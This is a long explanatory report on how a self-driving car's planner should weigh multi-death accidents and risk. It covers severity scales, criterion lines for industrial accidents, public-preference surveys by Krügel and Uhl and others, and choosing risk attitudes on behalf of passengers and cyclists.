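The coefficient λ sets how much more each additional death adds to severity than the one before, and the scale becomes linear as λ approaches zero. Since e^(2λ) − 1 equals (e^λ − 1)(e^λ + 1), two deaths are e^λ + 1 times as bad as one. The car stays in its lane if this ratio is above 3, which happens when λ is above ln 2, or about 0.69 per death.

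Control engineers usually write the exponential version as the entropic risk measure, where N is the uncertain number of deaths:

$$\rho(N) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda N}\bigr]$$

Taking the logarithm converts the result back into deaths without changing the ranking of manoeuvres, so the threshold is still ln 2, or about 0.69. For small λ, the measure is close to the expected number of deaths plus λ/2 times the variance. That approximation is too rough for the lane change, where it would give a threshold of 2.

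The two scales agree about one and two deaths at their thresholds, but they soon diverge.

| Deaths in one accident | Linear | n^1.58 | n² | Exponential, λ = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 38 | 100 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 50 | about 490 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ |

With the exponential scale, a car would accept the certain death of a cyclist to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a crash that kills 50 people in a coach. A designer would need to cap the number of deaths the scale counts or choose a much smaller λ, which would no longer keep the car in its lane.

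The exponential scale has a practical advantage. If two risks are independent, the entropic measure of their total is the sum of their separate measures, so a planner can calculate them one at a time, which risk-weighted expected utility does not allow. Deaths that no available choice can prevent also leave the exponential scale's ranking unchanged, but they can change the power scale's ranking, as a version of Thoma's rescue case shows. One victim is at the first accident and three are at the second. The certain rescue leaves three people dead, while the uncertain one leaves either one or four dead. The exponential scale ranks the certain rescue higher when λ is above 0.48, so a λ of 0.7 reproduces both of the choices that Thoma expects people to make. The power scale needs an exponent above about 2.26 to give the same ranking. Even with an exponent of 2.3, adding one victim whom nobody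 could save would make it rank the uncertain rescue higher.

### Why the second victim would count for more

At either threshold, two deaths in one crash are as bad as three deaths in separate crashes. The second victim counts twice as much as someone killed alone or, if we divide the total equally, each victim counts one and a half times as much. Pedestrians and cyclists are usually hit one at a time, while people in cars often travel together, so a steep scale would tend to shift protection from pedestrians and cyclists to people in full vehicles. It would also increase total deaths by keeping the car in its lane. In a million encounters like the lane change, staying in lane would kill about 3,000 people and changing lanes about 2,000.

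Thoma counts all lives equally and describes an interpretation of utility, popular among economists, that would let a designer do the same and still use a curved scale. On this interpretation, utilities are whatever numbers represent a consistent set of preferences, and they need not measure how good or bad an outcome is. An exponent of 1.6 would then represent a dislike of concentrated losses without implying that anyone's life is worth more. This avoids the awkward claim about the second victim but, like Pettigrew's method, mixes caution into the severity scale, which makes the scale harder to check.

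The main argument for a steep scale is that many deaths at once can do damage beyond the deaths themselves. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* imagines a remote village with two doctors who would be very hard to replace. Losing one would be a tragedy, but losing both would also leave the village without medical care. Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016) gives the example of the American president and vice president, who do not travel together for a similar reason.

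These examples depend more on who dies than on how many. If two strangers die in another car, society usually loses no function that it would have kept if they had died in separate crashes. Concentrating deaths in one accident can even reduce the wider harm. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and have a choice of four aircraft, one of which has an unidentified defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but flying together almost certainly leaves nobody grieving. People who share a car are often related, so Schelling's point applies to many double deaths on the road, although concentration increases the wider harm when a crash kills both parents of a child at home.

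Dread is another reason to give multi-death accidents extra weight. Stefánsson notes that Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train at Kaprun. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, and the steady fall in road deaths had been a cause for celebration. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic question the common view that people react more strongly to rare mass deaths simply because of a bias, and compare the population losses that the two kinds of risk cause over time. The answer for disasters would have little bearing on a crash with two victims instead of one.

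Public alarm also depends on more than the number of deaths. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against using any function of the number of deaths to represent an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents signal future trouble. Suppose a self-driving car kills one pedestrian because its software did not recognise her. That crash may reveal a fault in thousands of other cars, whereas a crash on black ice that kills four people may reveal nothing new. No exponent on the number of deaths can represent this difference, because the crash that killed fewer people causes more alarm.

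### Keeney's conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk

A steep scale can also make the planner distribute risk less equally. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that anyone who prefers to balance risks equally between people must have a risk-seeking utility function over the number of deaths. Such a person cannot also be averse to catastrophes, which Keeney defines as preferring a larger chance of few deaths to a smaller chance of many when the expected number is the same.

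The case of two people shows why. Suppose that their risks of death, p₁ and p₂, are independent and add up to a fixed total. Both die with probability p₁p₂, so the expected severity is

$$s(1)\,(p_1+p_2) + p_1p_2\,\bigl[s(2)-2s(1)\bigr]$$

Only the product p₁p₂ depends on how the risk is shared, and it is largest when the two risks are equal. If two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, the bracket is positive, so the planner reduces expected severity by moving risk from one person to the other until their risks are as unequal as possible.

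Stefánsson's example of the doctors illustrates the result. Suppose that either Ann dies for certain or each of the two doctors has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both options have one expected death, but the second has a 25% chance of killing both doctors. If a single death has a severity of 1 and a double death has a severity of 3, the second option scores 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. Ann's certain death scores only 1, so the planner would choose it.

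The conflict is much smaller when the risks are small. If two people each face an independent 0.1% risk of death, the chance that both die is one in a million, and giving a double death a severity of 3 instead of 2 raises the total expected severity by only 0.05%. But the double deaths that matter in traffic come mostly from single crashes, where the victims' risks are not independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, note that Keeney's assumption of independence makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes, and they work out when the conflict persists for dependent risks.

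When people share the same fate, a steep scale can lead the planner to choose an option that is worse for everyone involved. Suppose it must choose between a 45% chance that Ann and Bob both die and a coin toss that decides which one of them dies. The shared risk is better for both, because each has a 45% chance of dying instead of 50%. But if two deaths count as 3 and one death counts as 1, the shared risk scores 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and the coin toss scores 1, so the planner chooses the coin toss. Economists call this a violation of the Pareto principle, and Rheinberger and Treich list such violations among the drawbacks of welfare formulas that are sensitive to catastrophe.

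Most standard welfare formulas avoid that drawback by ignoring how deaths are grouped. Rheinberger and Treich show that a utilitarian sum gives the same score to one certain death and a 50% chance of two, and so do the common formulas that give priority to the worse-off. They also describe a formula by Bommier and Zuber that penalises grouped deaths. If a living person counts as 1 and a dead person as 0, this formula ranks options exactly as the entropic risk measure does, with its parameter ε equal to 1 − e^(−λ). The formula therefore keeps the car in its lane when ε is above one half.

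### Criterion lines for industrial accidents

Regulators of chemical plants and dams have long had to decide how much rarer a large accident should be than a small one. They plot the number of deaths n against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. The result is called an FN curve, and a site's curve should stay below a criterion line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general formula:

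$$F(n) \le \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the steepness of the line when both axes are logarithmic. With α = 1, the line is neutral because the product of frequency and deaths is the same at every point, as Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines*. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has α = 2 and C = 0.001 per year.

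| Accidents killing at least | Neutral line, same C | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 1 billion years |

According to TU Delft, the line is steeper because the public is averse to large numbers of deaths. The Dutch line served as a reference value, and authorities that allowed a site to exceed it had to justify the decision.

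Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof that judging options by such a line is equivalent to choosing the one with the smallest maximum of F(n) × n^α. For the lane change, this maximum is 0.003 for staying and 0.001 × 2^α for changing. The neutral line therefore favours changing lanes, and the Dutch line favours staying. The choice again switches at α = 1.58.

The proof also shows a weakness of the Dutch test, whose result depends only on the worst point on a site's curve. Suppose the only possible accident at one site kills exactly ten people and happens on average 1.1 times in 100,000 years. That site fails the test, while another passes with a curve that lies exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 100. If severity is the square of the number of deaths, the site that passes has about eight times the expected severity of the other. Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is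 Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions, and recommended minimising expected disutility instead. A planner that minimises the expected total of n^a over all possible accidents follows that advice.

Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed a different test, which limits the sum of the expected number of deaths per year and three times the standard deviation. A 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths have the same expected value, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. This test would keep the car in its lane if applied to a single manoeuvre, but it would also make the car refuse almost any risk. For a one-in-50-million chance of killing a cyclist, three standard deviations are about 21,000 times the expected number of deaths. The advisers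 designed the test for national totals, where ratios this large are less likely.

Both countries whose rules are best documented here have since moved away from a fixed penalty for large accidents. The Dutch Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024 (Boeve and Groothuijse, *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht*, 2024). The act no longer prescribes the FN curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, and they may still calculate the curve.

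Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumed a slope of 1 in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for assessing major chemical sites and later withdrew. The guidance made the expected number of deaths the preferred measure because research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical penalty for scale. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, however, HSE asks those who weigh the cost of a safety measure to consider the potential for many deaths at once. Britain thus left the concern about large accidents to judgement, but a planner that chooses a trajectory ten times a second does not have that option.

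### Whether people want extra protection from large accidents

To test whether people are averse to catastrophes, researchers must hold the expected number of deaths constant and vary only how the deaths are grouped. Otherwise, someone might avoid the larger accident because it has more expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen pointed to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option in which deaths are more concentrated. Three pointed to catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

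Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people in 1995 whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, but people who disagreed with the statement could also have thought the two equally bad. When deciding how to spend a safety budget, 23% of the same people preferred to prevent large accidents.

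Some of the other evidence is about fairness more than catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses, and the review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the variance is only slightly higher with equal doses, at 9 rather than 8.75. Participants' judgments of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so they were probably responding to the unequal treatment.

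A study with the opposite finding has the same problem. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked participants to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk of death for every member. For a group of 100, with a 1% risk each, 100 of 118 participants chose the certain death, which rules out two or more deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risk.

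The remaining evidence for catastrophe aversion comes from settings unlike ordinary driving. Hubert and colleagues questioned 22 senior French administrators in 1991, and some of their answers may have reflected their responsibility for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion in 2006 when they asked about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths.

Rheinberger's 2010 study is closer to the decision a car has to make. Participants chose between road-safety scenarios that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed, with between one and six deaths a year. An exponent of 0.84 best fitted their choices, making two deaths in one accident about 1.8 times as bad as one. With that exponent, changing lanes scores 0.0018 and staying scores 0.003, so the car changes lanes by a wider margin than with a linear scale. Participants said afterwards that they would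 hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random event. A 2012 Swedish traffic-safety study by Carlsson and colleagues also found that the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths. Among public administrators, about 40% favoured preventing small accidents, 40% favoured preventing large ones, and 20% had no preference.

These findings make it harder to justify an exponent of 1.6 by appealing to public opinion about road accidents, but they do not show that 0.84 is the right exponent. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people may fail to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, and few would defend a planner that valued each life less because others were lost with it. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants had to take the unfamiliar position of planning for a whole society. An advantage of a linear scale is that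 the designer does not have to decide which of these responses were considered judgements.

The wording of the question can also reverse the result. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman later gave both the deaths and the lives saved for each option, and 43% chose the certain programme, roughly midway between his results for the two one-sided versions. A survey about self-driving cars that mentions only possible deaths could therefore make the public look less averse to large accidents than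 one that also mentions survivors.

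## What the public-preference studies measured and what they show

Most of the evidence on large accidents comes from questions about national safety programmes. Krügel and Uhl instead asked how a self-driving car should behave, varying both the chance of an accident and the number of people it would kill. Few of their questions distinguish risk aversion from a preference for minimising expected harm, so the surveys are much stronger evidence against minimising collision probability than for a risk-averse rule.

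### Five people against one

In surveys published in 2022, Krügel and Uhl gave 1,011 people in the United States one dilemma each. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. Giving the five a 1% chance of getting out of the way made almost no difference (91%). The share who would sacrifice the single person fell gradually as the five's chance of escaping rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, and was 49% at the highest of these.

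The remaining participants judged the narrow-road case, with one road worker on one side and five on the other. The single worker's chance of an accident was always 1.0%, while the chance for the five was 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the chances were equal, 90% of these participants put the single worker at risk. As in the trolley case, that share fell as the risk to the five fell, and Krügel describes the judgements in the two cases as virtually identical.

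About half of the participants sacrificed the single person even when the five were only a fifth as likely to be hit as that person. Someone minimising the chance of a collision would endanger the five whenever they were less likely to be hit, so this is good evidence that many people reject that objective.

We can learn much less from the surveys about the choice between expected harm and risk aversion. In the trolley versions with a 100%, 80% or 50% chance of an accident, endangering the five means 5, 4 or 2.5 expected deaths against one, so both rules favor sacrificing the single person. At 20% the expected deaths are equal, and no scenario used a lower probability. No participant had to accept extra expected deaths to avoid the worst outcome, as Thoma's lane change requires.

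The gradual decline is hard to reconcile with either rule. Participants who endangered the five at 80% or 50% chose the option with more expected deaths and the worse possible outcome, which neither expected harm nor a convex risk function recommends. Some may have been minimising the chance of an accident, and some may have refused on principle to divert a trolley. Krügel and Uhl's conclusion that people want to balance probability against severity therefore covers some people who give severity less weight than expected harm does.

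The near-even split at the 20% point suggests that the typical participant was roughly neutral towards risk. Suppose that a person weights a small probability p as p^δ and counts n deaths as n^a. This person puts the single worker at risk if

$$5^a \times 0.002^\delta > 0.01^\delta \iff a > \delta$$

To stay in lane in Thoma's case, the same person would need a value of a more than 1.58 times δ. Participants who deliberately endangered the five did not meet even the weaker condition. To find out whether those who endangered the single worker meet the stronger one, researchers would have to lower the risk to the five workers to about 0.08%, where endangering the single worker means two and a half times as many expected deaths as endangering the five.

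### An unplanned common-ratio test

In a common-ratio test, people choose between two risks, and then between the same two outcomes with both probabilities divided by the same number. Expected utility requires the same choice both times, because the division doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows the choice to change.

The road-worker scenarios have the same numbers of victims as the trolley scenarios, but every probability is divided by 100, so the two sets together form such a test. Krügel and Uhl did not plan this test or analyse their data this way; the inference is this report's own. The table gives each rule's score for endangering the five divided by its score for endangering the single person. A ratio above 1 means that following the rule sacrifices the single person.

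| Five's chance of an accident, relative to the one's | Collision probability | Expected harm | REU, r(p) = p², trolley | REU, r(p) = p², road workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.51 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.004 |

In the last row, r(p) = p² gives the trolley's 20% chance of killing five people a weight of 0.36. Endangering the five then scores 1.8, against 1 for the single person's certain death. For the road workers, the scores are nearly tied, at 0.01998 and 0.0199. If most participants had this attitude to risk, a clear majority should have sacrificed the single person in the trolley scenario, and opinion should have divided about evenly over the road workers. But the trolley scenario had already divided people almost evenly, and judgements about the road workers were virtually identical to those about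 the trolley.

A curved severity scale does not make this version of REU fit both cases. If five deaths counted as only 2.8 times as bad as one (an exponent of about 0.63), r(p) = p² would predict the even split over the trolley. But endangering the five road workers would then be only 0.56 times as bad as endangering the single one, so most people should have chosen to endanger the five. Expected harm on a linear scale predicts indifference in both cases. So does a steep loss weight p^δ, at least approximately, if the severity scale has the same exponent δ. That combination favors changing lanes in Thoma's case, so it would not give a designer a reason to keep the car in its lane.

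The inference is limited because different people answered the two sets of questions, and the stories differed in more than their probabilities. Diverting a trolley means intervening, while the car must pass one side or the other. Reluctance to intervene could have lowered the number who sacrificed the single person in the trolley scenario and hidden an effect of risk weighting. The responses show no sign of such reluctance when the risks are equal, since 92% and 90% chose to endanger the single person, but it might grow once the five have a good chance of escaping.

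Sampling error could also have hidden a moderate shift. With 1,011 people spread over ten scenarios, each had about 100 answers, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two scenarios would not be statistically significant. The shares also don't measure how strongly anyone felt. A share of 49% could come from indifferent people or from two firmly opposed camps.

Some participants may have guessed. None of the rules gives a reason to endanger the five workers when the risks are equal, yet 10% of participants chose to. If guessers split evenly between the two options, about a fifth of participants guessed. Guessing at that rate would shrink any real difference between the scenarios by about a fifth but would not remove it.

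### Choosing a position between two vehicles

Participants in Krügel and Uhl's German survey saw a self-driving car on a screen between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps to choose its driving position. They learned that a collision was very unlikely, that it became more likely as the distance shrank, that the car could not hit both road users, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars under the vehicles showed the collision probabilities. The total probability was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards the sides.

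The 29 situations differed in the number of passengers in the neighbouring cars. In some, a cyclist replaced one of the cars, and in some, participants were asked to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Of the 4,104 people who started the survey, 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and then each positioned the car in one situation.

On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people. In Krügel's regression for an empty self-driving car, increasing the passengers on one side from one to five, while keeping one on the other, moved the car about nine steps towards the single passenger. The pattern was weaker when the vehicle with more people was on the right. With one passenger on the left and two, three or five on the right, the empty car's average position did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel suggests that German drivers may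 have been thinking of the emergency lane they must form in traffic jams, which runs between the far left lane and the others.

Expected harm also moves the car off centre, by an amount that we can calculate. Let the left vehicle carry n₁ people and the right one n₂, and let x be the distance the self-driving car moves to the right of the middle. If collision probability falls exponentially with distance at a rate k, and c is the chance of hitting either vehicle from the middle, the expected number of deaths is

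$$E(x) = c\,\bigl(n_1e^{-kx}+n_2e^{kx}\bigr)$$

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

$$-n_1e^{-kx}+n_2e^{kx}=0 \;\Rightarrow\; e^{2kx}=\frac{n_1}{n_2} \;\Rightarrow\; x=\frac{\ln(n_1/n_2)}{2k}$$

The car moves towards the vehicle with fewer people until the expected deaths on the two sides are equal. If one vehicle carries five people and the other carries one, this position reduces expected deaths by 25% compared with the middle but raises the chance of a collision by 34%. If both carry the same number of people (n₁ = n₂), the car stays in the middle (x = 0), which minimises both expected harm and the probability of a collision.

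REU with a smooth risk function puts the car in almost the same place. When both collisions are rare, the risk function multiplies all of E(x) by nearly the same constant, as it did for other pairs of rare accidents, so the minimum barely moves. Slider responses therefore cannot distinguish expected harm from moderate pure risk aversion, no matter how many people take part.

If severity is n^a, the shift becomes a ln(n₁/n₂)/(2k), so a larger exponent moves the car further, and an exponent of 1.58 increases the shift by 58%. But a and k, the rate at which danger falls with distance, enter the formula only as a ratio. A participant who dreads the larger accident could therefore choose the same positions in every situation as one who thinks the danger falls off slowly. To estimate a, researchers would need to know how quickly each participant thought the danger fell, and reading that from the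 height of a red bar leaves plenty of room for error.

The survey also measured participants' attitude to financial risk. On average, they would pay only €12.86 for a coin toss that pays €100 or nothing. If they valued every euro equally, that price implies r(p) = p^k with k of about 3. These bids did not predict where people put the car. This result is consistent with smooth REU, in which a person with an exponent of 3 and a risk-neutral person choose nearly the same position. It is also consistent with the simpler idea that caution about money has little to do with judgements about traffic.

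Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they had understood the task. This time, 51 people had to place the car where they, as its passenger, were least likely to have a collision. Their average position was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. Another 57 people compared two pictures, and 50 of them correctly picked the one with the car in the middle. The shift in the main survey was therefore probably deliberate. However, the standard error of 1.75 for the 51 placements implies that individual answers typically differed from the average by about 12 steps, more than the nine-step shift itself. The average shift is therefore better evidence than the number of people who left the middle.

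### Eight countries and the passenger's own risk

Krügel and Uhl then compared the preferences of almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed accident probability against severity rather than simply minimising probability, and the balance they struck hardly differed between countries. The earlier findings are therefore unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to Germany or the United States.

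In the German survey, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, although every collision was fatal and the cyclist was no more vulnerable than the passenger. With one person on each side, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the larger eight-country study, participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify, and the injury model in an expected-harm planner already provides that protection.

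Earlier research on crashes had found a conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy. In six surveys, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked participants about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passengers. As Krügel recounts, participants thought the sacrifice more moral the more pedestrians it saved, but were much less willing to buy a car that would make it. Bonnefon and his colleagues called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. In the German slider survey, however, people chose similar positions whether or not they imagined themselves in the car, and in the eight-country study the dilemma did not appear in any country.

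Krügel takes this to mean that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, just as someone may enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a chance of getting out alive. This explanation is plausible because, in the example with five people against one, the expected-harm position raises the passenger's very small collision risk by about a third.

But the slider results conflict with the earlier findings less than they seem to. The slider measured where people thought the car should drive, not which car they would buy, so someone could put the car off centre in the survey and still prefer to buy one that keeps to the middle. Bonnefon's participants also approved of the sacrifice when they or a relative were in the car, although less strongly.

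The data are also too imprecise to show whether participants counted their own lives. With two people on the left and one on the right, a participant in the self-driving car who counts everyone involved weighs three deaths against two, and should move the car only 58% as far as someone who leaves themselves out. Krügel and Uhl compared the positions passengers chose with those chosen for an empty car, once leaving the participant out of the possible victims and once including them. They found no significant difference in either comparison, although at least one should show a difference if participants were minimizing expected harm.

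Tolksdorf and colleagues cite the slider survey to support their planner, which takes on slightly more risk to reduce the risk to others. They describe this behaviour as consistent with human driving, but the survey recorded how people say a car should behave, not how they drive. A designer who wanted to match real drivers would need measurements from the road.

### Answers that depend on more than risk

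Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) found a strong preference for the default of staying in the lane. In their scenarios, a car could stay in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and endanger a bystander. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) summarises the results. More people chose to swerve as the pedestrian's risk rose, but when they did not know the bystander's risk, they preferred the car to stay in its lane even at 80%. When asked for the lowest collision probability at which the car should swerve, more people answered "never" for an autonomous car than for a human driver.

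This preference makes it more likely that some people would stay in lane in Thoma's case only because staying is the default. The narrow-road scenarios avoid this problem because the car has to endanger one side or the other, and neither is the default. The Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?* connected the study by Meder and colleagues with the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, and asked whether emergency braking should have been the default after the car detected a hazard. Such a default would help most when the software has little information about how risky the alternatives are.

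People also respond to what a car does after a crash. In a separate survey with Bryn Balcombe, Krügel and Uhl gave 1,138 Americans a trolley-like choice between two risky manoeuvres. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after a collision from one manoeuvre but not the other. Neither the probability nor the severity of the collision changed (it was fatal either way), but the difference in the car's behaviour substantially affected which manoeuvre people chose. An analyst who inferred a risk function from those choices would mistake disapproval of hit-and-run driving for an attitude to risk.

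The answers a study offers also affect its results. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) discusses a dispute over the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million decisions about unavoidable crashes. Participants showed strong preferences for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray suspected that forcing a choice between two victims or groups had exaggerated such preferences. When their own participants had only two options, 99.6% wanted cars to save more lives. When participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, the figure fell to 60.0%.

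Part of that fall came from the wording. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die. After Bigman and Gray changed the wording, 81.6% chose to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, replied that their participants could correct their results with a slider, and that the preference for saving more lives remained strong. Paulo and colleagues answered that people may have wanted to stay consistent with the choices they had just made. They added that "equality" could mean either ignoring personal characteristics or tossing a coin, and that few people would support a coin toss that killed the larger group half the time.

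Krügel and Uhl's scenarios with five people against one had only two options, so the same doubt applies to their 49%. At the 20% point, someone who minimises expected deaths has no preference and would probably have wanted an option such as "either is acceptable". The result would favour risk neutrality if many people had chosen that option, whereas the even split would more likely reflect real disagreement if few had.

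### Whether public preferences should guide design

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole approach. He compares the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He thinks public morality develops over a long time through history, art and argument, and that instant answers to an online game do not measure it. Krügel reviews other critics, who object that surveys collect preferences without the reasons for them, that some preferences are racist, and that most respondents have little experience of self-driving cars.

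Public preferences can be relevant to a moral question without settling it. Paulo and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice. They also question whether experts are more reliable than the public, since studies have not found that philosophical training makes moral judgements less sensitive to the order or framing of the questions. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, says the project was never meant to decide the matter by poll. He regrets that German citizens had no chance to state their preferences when the experts on the national ethics commission disagreed.

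Harris's legal objection is weaker for ordinary driving than for unavoidable crashes. He cites an English case of 1884 in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves. Paulo and colleagues reply that a legislature can change the law, and that regulating future traffic differs from judging what someone did in an emergency. A more direct reply for small risks is that the law already allows people to drive, and every position in a lane exposes someone to some danger, so a designer cannot avoid distributing risk by refusing to choose.

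Krügel argues that engineers can estimate a risk but have no special authority to say whether it is acceptable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the belief that they do a technocratic fallacy. Since moral theory has no agreed method for judging risks either, Krügel suggests asking the public, who will bear them. In their preprint on the slider survey, Krügel and Uhl go further and propose that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build "aggregate consensus".

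However, an average can hide disagreement. If one person moves the car ten steps to the left and another moves it ten to the right, the average is the middle, which neither chose. The 49% result raises the same problem, because any rule for that case would go against about half of the participants. Paulo and colleagues also insist that a society must be able to overrule a majority that prefers to sacrifice a minority on dubious grounds. The number of victims is a better ground than prejudice, but a rule based on it still shifts risk onto cyclists and people who travel alone.

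Some researchers want to collect better data on moral judgements. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes a technique, from Veljko Dubljević and colleagues at North Carolina State University, for studying judgements about low-stakes driving decisions such as slightly exceeding the speed limit. The researchers tried it on philosophers, whom they considered the most critical audience, and want to use the resulting data to train self-driving cars. Low-stakes decisions are closer to a planner's routine work, and participants have real experience of them. But judgements about them reveal little about how to weigh one death against several, so they cannot supply the severity scale or the risk function.

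The surveys are more useful for rejecting collision-probability minimisation than for setting a risk function. Rejecting it requires only that people care about severity, and the results from trolley scenarios, lane positions and samples from eight countries all support that. Existing road policy also takes severity into account. Krügel notes that many countries replace junctions with roundabouts to reduce serious injuries, although accidents overall are more likely at a roundabout. Setting a risk function would require stable answers to choices in which risk aversion increases expected deaths, and Krügel and Uhl's published scenarios with five people against one contain no such choice.

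The surveys on catastrophe aversion mostly contradict Hansson's claim that many people would give major disasters more than their proportional weight, and the even split at the 20% point does not support it for accidents with five victims. A manufacturer that added such a weighting would therefore need a justification other than public demand. Krügel and Uhl stress transparency when manufacturers and the public disagree about guiding principles, and a manufacturer could provide it by publishing how heavily its planner penalizes a fatal collision relative to a minor one.

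## Choosing a risk attitude on other people's behalf

A manufacturer that cannot take its risk function from public opinion still has to build some attitude to risk into its cars, and other people bear the consequences. A passenger can decline to ride, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to the car's settings and usually doesn't know what they are.

Buchak's defence of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) concerns people who take risks for themselves. If several attitudes to risk are rational, a designer choosing for someone else needs to know more than the probability and severity of each injury. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, distinguishes three views about which attitude to use. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any rational attitude, including their own. On the required view, they must use one particular attitude, whatever the people affected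 would prefer. On the deferential view, they must use the attitude of the person affected, or their best guess at it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply these views to AI agents, systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision.

### A passenger and a cyclist who disagree

Suppose a car with one passenger comes round a bend beside a cyclist, and a fallen tree is blocking most of the road. If the car brakes hard, it will skid, and the passenger and the cyclist will each certainly suffer an injury of severity 1. If it steers for the gap beside the tree, there is a 60% chance that both are unhurt and a 40% chance of a crash that causes each an injury of severity 2.

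The two people agree on these numbers but not on what to do. The passenger is risk-neutral and prefers the gap, which has an expected harm of 0.8. The cyclist has the risk function r(p) = p², which gives the gap a risk-weighted harm of 1.28, and so prefers braking.

The permissive view allows the designer to build in either manoeuvre. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends choosing more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, because the decider will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma replies that if the decider may really choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why the decider may not also be more daring than those others would be.

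On the required view, the car takes the gap if the required attitude is risk neutrality and brakes if that attitude is cautious enough, whatever the passenger and the cyclist want.

The deferential view is hard to apply because the car can't follow both people's risk attitudes. A designer could score each manoeuvre for each person using that person's own risk function, and then add the scores. Braking has a slightly lower score than the gap, 2 against 0.8 + 1.28 = 2.08, so the car brakes. But if the chance of a crash were between 29% and about 38%, the car would take the gap even though the cyclist would reject it.

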